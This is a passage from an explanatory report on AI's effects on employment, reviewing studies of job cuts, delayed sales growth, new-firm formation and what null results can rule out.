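The tasks AI takes over determine who loses work, but whether the firm as a whole grows depends on sales. Total staff stays the same if sales rise by about 18 percent, but the firm would need 60 percent more sales to keep all 40 juniors. Knowing which tasks AI takes over is therefore more useful for predicting which jobs a firm will cut than for predicting its headcount.

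It is plausible but not yet established that AI is leading the same firms to expand output and close entry-level jobs. Staff records at the adopters that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied fit this pattern. Juniors make up about 41 percent of staff at these firms, so a 9 percent drop in juniors reduces total staff by about 4 percent, which an increase of a little over 6 percent in senior staff would offset. However, their evidence doesn't show that AI caused any of the senior growth, which had begun years earlier. They also did not measure sales. Hampole and colleagues did, but they did not separate juniors from seniors.

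A firm that grows this way still has to replace the seniors who leave. If 7 of the bookkeeping firm's 72 seniors leave each year and it promotes 3 of its 30 juniors, it must hire 4 experienced people from outside. It can probably recruit them from rivals. But if those rivals have also closed their entry-level jobs, they will all be competing for fewer experienced people each year, unless AI learns to do seniors' work too.

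## Whether job cuts come before expansion

A firm can stop hiring juniors within months of buying AI software, but it may need years to find enough customers to fill the time the software saves. Studies that follow adopters for two or three years could therefore find job losses at firms that will eventually grow.

Suppose the 100-person bookkeeping firm becomes 10 percent more productive, cuts its price, and eventually sells 20 percent more. Businesses rarely change bookkeepers, so each year the firm's sales close only a fifth of the gap to the level they are heading for. The table compares a productivity gain that arrives all at once with one spread in equal steps over seven years.

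| Years since adoption | Staff if the gain arrives at once | Staff if it arrives over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 99 |
| 3 | 100 | 99 |
| 7 | 105 | 101 |
| Eventually | 109 | 109 |

If the productivity gain arrives all at once, an economist would find 5 percent fewer jobs after one year and 5 percent more after seven. If it arrives gradually, sales nearly keep up with each step, and the firm's headcount never falls much more than one person below where it started.

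### Existing products and new ones

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, model this delay for a whole economy:

1. Firms give a task to AI when the computing, plus the staff time needed to check the result, costs less than a person doing the task. Existing products then need less labour at once.
2. Sales of existing products rise towards a higher level, closing half the gap in about three and a half years.
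3. AI also makes new products easier to start, so founders begin more projects. They do most of the early work themselves, without a wage, and some projects fail, so paid jobs come later.
4. People grow richer and choose to work somewhat fewer hours.

In the main simulation, AI becomes 50 percent more efficient at using computing power, and starting a project takes 25 percent less effort. The effect on hired hours depends on how quickly AI's efficiency improves.

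| Time the gain takes to arrive | Largest fall in hired hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| None (sudden) | 4.6% | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 1.1% | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 0.4% | 6.1 |
| 7 years | 0.23% | 6.9 |
| 10 years | 0.07% | 7.3 |

After 15 years, hours are 0.3 percent higher than they would have been without AI, whether the gain is sudden or takes seven years. In the seven-year case, products that existed at the start use 1.8 percent fewer hours by that point, while new products add 2.1 percent. Hours dip first almost entirely because sales take time to grow. If existing products could expand instantly, even a sudden gain would cut hours by only 0.07 percent.

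The long-run recovery in hours depends on how people respond to higher incomes. If they prefer more leisure than the main version of the model assumes, hours are still 0.5 percent lower after 15 years, although consumption is 5.5 percent higher. Wages in the model fall by about 9 percent immediately after the sudden gain, which softens the fall in hours. Employers rarely cut pay that fast, so a real shock of this size would probably eliminate more jobs.

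Esposito and Zhang work for micro1, an AI company that could benefit if people believe that job losses will be temporary, but their paper also reports the versions in which hours do not recover. The sizes of the two improvements are assumptions, so the simulations are better evidence that speed matters than of how many jobs AI will eliminate.

### New firms in the computing era

Esposito and Zhang looked for the same sequence in US Census Bureau records from the years when computers spread. Firms that were operating before 1978 had 5.7 million fewer jobs in 1998 than in 1978. Firms founded in 1978 or later had 45.7 million jobs by 1998, or 42 percent of payroll employment. Each year's new firms still had about 80 percent of their initial jobs after five years.

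These totals do not identify an effect of technology, as Esposito and Zhang accept. In any 20 years some firms close and others open, and a restaurant founded in 1990 counts as a new firm whether or not it owns a computer. In the year it opens, a new firm can only add jobs, whereas an existing firm can add or cut them. But the totals do show how much a study can miss if it follows only existing firms, as most studies of AI adopters do.

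To better isolate the effect of technology, they compared 84 industries by how closely the automation patents of the 1980s matched the work people did there. The table shows the difference in employment associated with one standard deviation more exposure to these patents, as a percentage of the industry's total employment in 1978. Margins of error are in brackets.

| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
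| Firms operating before 1977 | −5.0 (± 3.7) | −9.4 (± 13) |
| Firms founded from 1977 on | +0.8 (± 2.6) | +5.9 (± 14) |

Only the early loss at older firms is clearly different from zero. By 1998 the margins of error are larger than the estimates, so the later gain at new firms could be due to chance. Even if the estimates are accurate, new firms had replaced only about 63 percent of the older firms' losses after two decades, a much slower recovery than in the simulations. Some of the missing jobs may have appeared in other industries, which this comparison does not cover.

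Esposito and Zhang applied the same method to 72 industries from the end of 2022 to early 2026. Industries more exposed to AI language models did not clearly differ from others in jobs at either existing or newly opened workplaces. Their model predicts this if the gain is arriving over about seven years, but we would see the same result if AI had no effect.

Business registrations and start-up counts give earlier signs of new firms. Marchesi and Tang, cited by Esposito and Zhang, found that firm formation rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI can help with the work of starting a business. Bena, Bian and Giannetti put the increase at about 20 percent in industries whose tasks are more exposed to AI, but the new firms were smaller than usual, and many may never hire anyone.

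Official statistics can also miss new work for a while because solo founders and independent contractors do not appear on payrolls. If new work takes two years on average to show up in the records, the dip of 0.23 percent looks like 0.84 percent, and the recovery seems to take more than nine years instead of seven.

### The order of events at adopting firms

American factories provide some direct evidence of early losses followed by growth, a pattern economists call a J-curve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before generative AI. At first, factories that used more AI became less productive, held more unfinished goods and shed workers. Over the longer period from 2017 to 2021, however, greater use of AI was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent, while total manufacturing employment fell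 by 1.5 percent.

The later growth is measured only among firms that survived the early losses, so it overstates how well the average adopter recovered. The size of those losses is also very uncertain. A simple comparison puts the productivity loss at 1.3 percent for one standard deviation more AI use. An instrumental-variable estimate based on whether factories lacked AI expertise puts it at 44 percent, which McElheran and colleagues do not consider typical.

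Listed companies show a different order. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, presented at a Bank of Finland conference in June, Rice and Guerrini (2026) identified adopters from quarterly earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. A language model read the sentences about AI in 340,361 calls from 2010 to 2025 and judged whether the company was actually using or investing in it. Rice and Guerrini counted a company as an adopter after two consecutive quarters of use or investment. They then matched 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that had similar size, growth and profits but had never adopted AI.

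| Adopters' annual growth relative to matched companies | Before late 2022 | From late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (could be due to chance) |
| Employment | −0.3 points (could be due to chance) | −0.7 points |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (weak evidence) |

Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' sales grew more slowly than those of similar companies, but their headcount did not clearly lag. Since then, their sales have kept pace while their headcount has grown more slowly. Rice and Guerrini suggest that companies first faced the costs of adjusting to AI, then needed fewer people once generative AI could do more of their staff's work.

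The table divides the data by calendar date, not by time since adoption. A company that adopted AI in 2020 appears in the left column for its first years and in the right column after that. Its employment may have grown more slowly after 2022 because generative AI differs from earlier AI, or because companies take a few years to reduce their staff after adopting any kind of AI. Interest rates also rose around then. Managers who were already planning to restructure may also have been more likely to talk about AI.

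Adopters showed no sign of recovery within three years. Their employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than that of matched companies throughout, which would leave them with about 3 percent fewer staff. An earlier version of the study, which counted a single mention of AI use as adoption, found a shortfall that grew from 0.7 points in the first year to 2.1 in the third.

Three years may be too short to see a recovery. Firms that adopt AI may never regain the lost jobs, even if the economy as a whole does. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, existing products still use less labour after 15 years, and the new jobs come from other products, which other firms may make.

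### What findings of no effect can rule out

Economists have often found no clear difference in employment between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large a job loss these studies could miss.

According to surveys, American workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Each hour spent with AI therefore saved about 0.36 hours. If employers turned all of that time into job cuts, an occupation that used AI for 10 percent of its hours would have about 3.6 percent fewer jobs. This full-conversion case has a value of 0.36 on Meng and Chen's scale.

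They then repeated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, using US survey data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3 percent relative to less exposed ones, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 5.0 percent, or 0.39 on the scale, to a rise of 7.6 percent. Full conversion, in which employers turn every saved hour into job cuts, would have caused a fall of about 4.6 percent. The data are therefore compatible with both full conversion and no job losses. A second comparison gave an upper bound of 0.45, against 0.35 for full conversion.

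The gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is small enough for minor choices of method to matter. One version of the calculation seemed to rule out full conversion until Meng and Chen increased the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost two million. They also chose parts of the method after seeing the results.

A more important assumption is that the time workers spend using AI varies between occupations in proportion to a measure of the tasks people use AI for. If the variation were over 10 percent stronger than that, the first comparison would rule out full conversion. Surveys of 22 broad occupational groups suggest it is much weaker, which would leave even larger job losses possible, but differences between broad groups are only a rough guide to differences between individual occupations.

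Some findings of no effect are more informative than others. A separate calculation for the Danish workplaces that Humlum and Vestergaard studied suggests that employers turned at most about a third of the saved time into job losses. This estimate assumes that all the job losses were among young workers and that all chatbot users save about the same amount of time.

These studies found no clear effect, so AI may still have affected jobs, but they are not evidence of large losses. The best estimate in the first comparison is a small gain for exposed occupations. Even if employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, total employment would be only about 2 percent lower, unless AI also does work that employees do not report in surveys of their own time.

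Surveys of firms have a similar limit. A 2 percent job loss at a firm with 20 staff is less than half a job, so many of the firms that told the Census Bureau AI had made no difference may have been unable to notice one. Effects this small may show up in hiring before they show up in headcount, as they did at companies that bought Copilot.

### Faster adoption and more capable agents

Faster adoption makes the early job losses larger. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a gain that arrives over two years cuts hours nearly five times as much as one that arrives over seven, although hours also recover sooner. Workers have taken up AI quickly. By the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, a level that computers took 16 years to reach after the first mass-market models. But they used it for only about 6 percent of their working hours, so most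 of the effect on jobs may be still to come.

Some displaced workers may leave the labour force permanently even if jobs return. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy in which AI eventually takes over the same amount of work however fast it spreads. Displaced workers need retraining, but places are limited. If adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. If it takes 4.4 years, the peak rate of displacement is more than three times as high. Queues for retraining then lengthen, more people give up and retire or claim disability benefits, and the share who leave rises to 26 percent.

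AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2 percent for the faster path to make up for these losses, or by 12 percent if time outside work has no value. The model assumes retraining capacity is fixed, but governments could reduce the number of people who leave by expanding it in time.

AI agents that work for hours without help could bring job cuts forward, because they can take over existing work with less reorganisation. They could also bring new products forward, because they can build a prototype or handle a new firm's paperwork. In one version of Esposito and Zhang's model, doubling both the efficiency gain and the saving in start-up effort raises the long-run increase in hours worked from about 0.3 to 0.5 percent. However, the model assumes that checking AI's work always takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the work. Agents that needed less checking would leave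 fewer jobs in the new firms.

Expansion may then create few jobs for people. In a simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, human employment fell even though firms grew from 250 to 312 positions, because AI filled more than a third of the jobs. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models industries in which some firms use only machines and others only people. In this model, job losses can be gradual at first and then sudden, because firms that employ people close once machine-only firms can produce more cheaply. New firms, which created many jobs in the computing era, would then add output without adding jobs.
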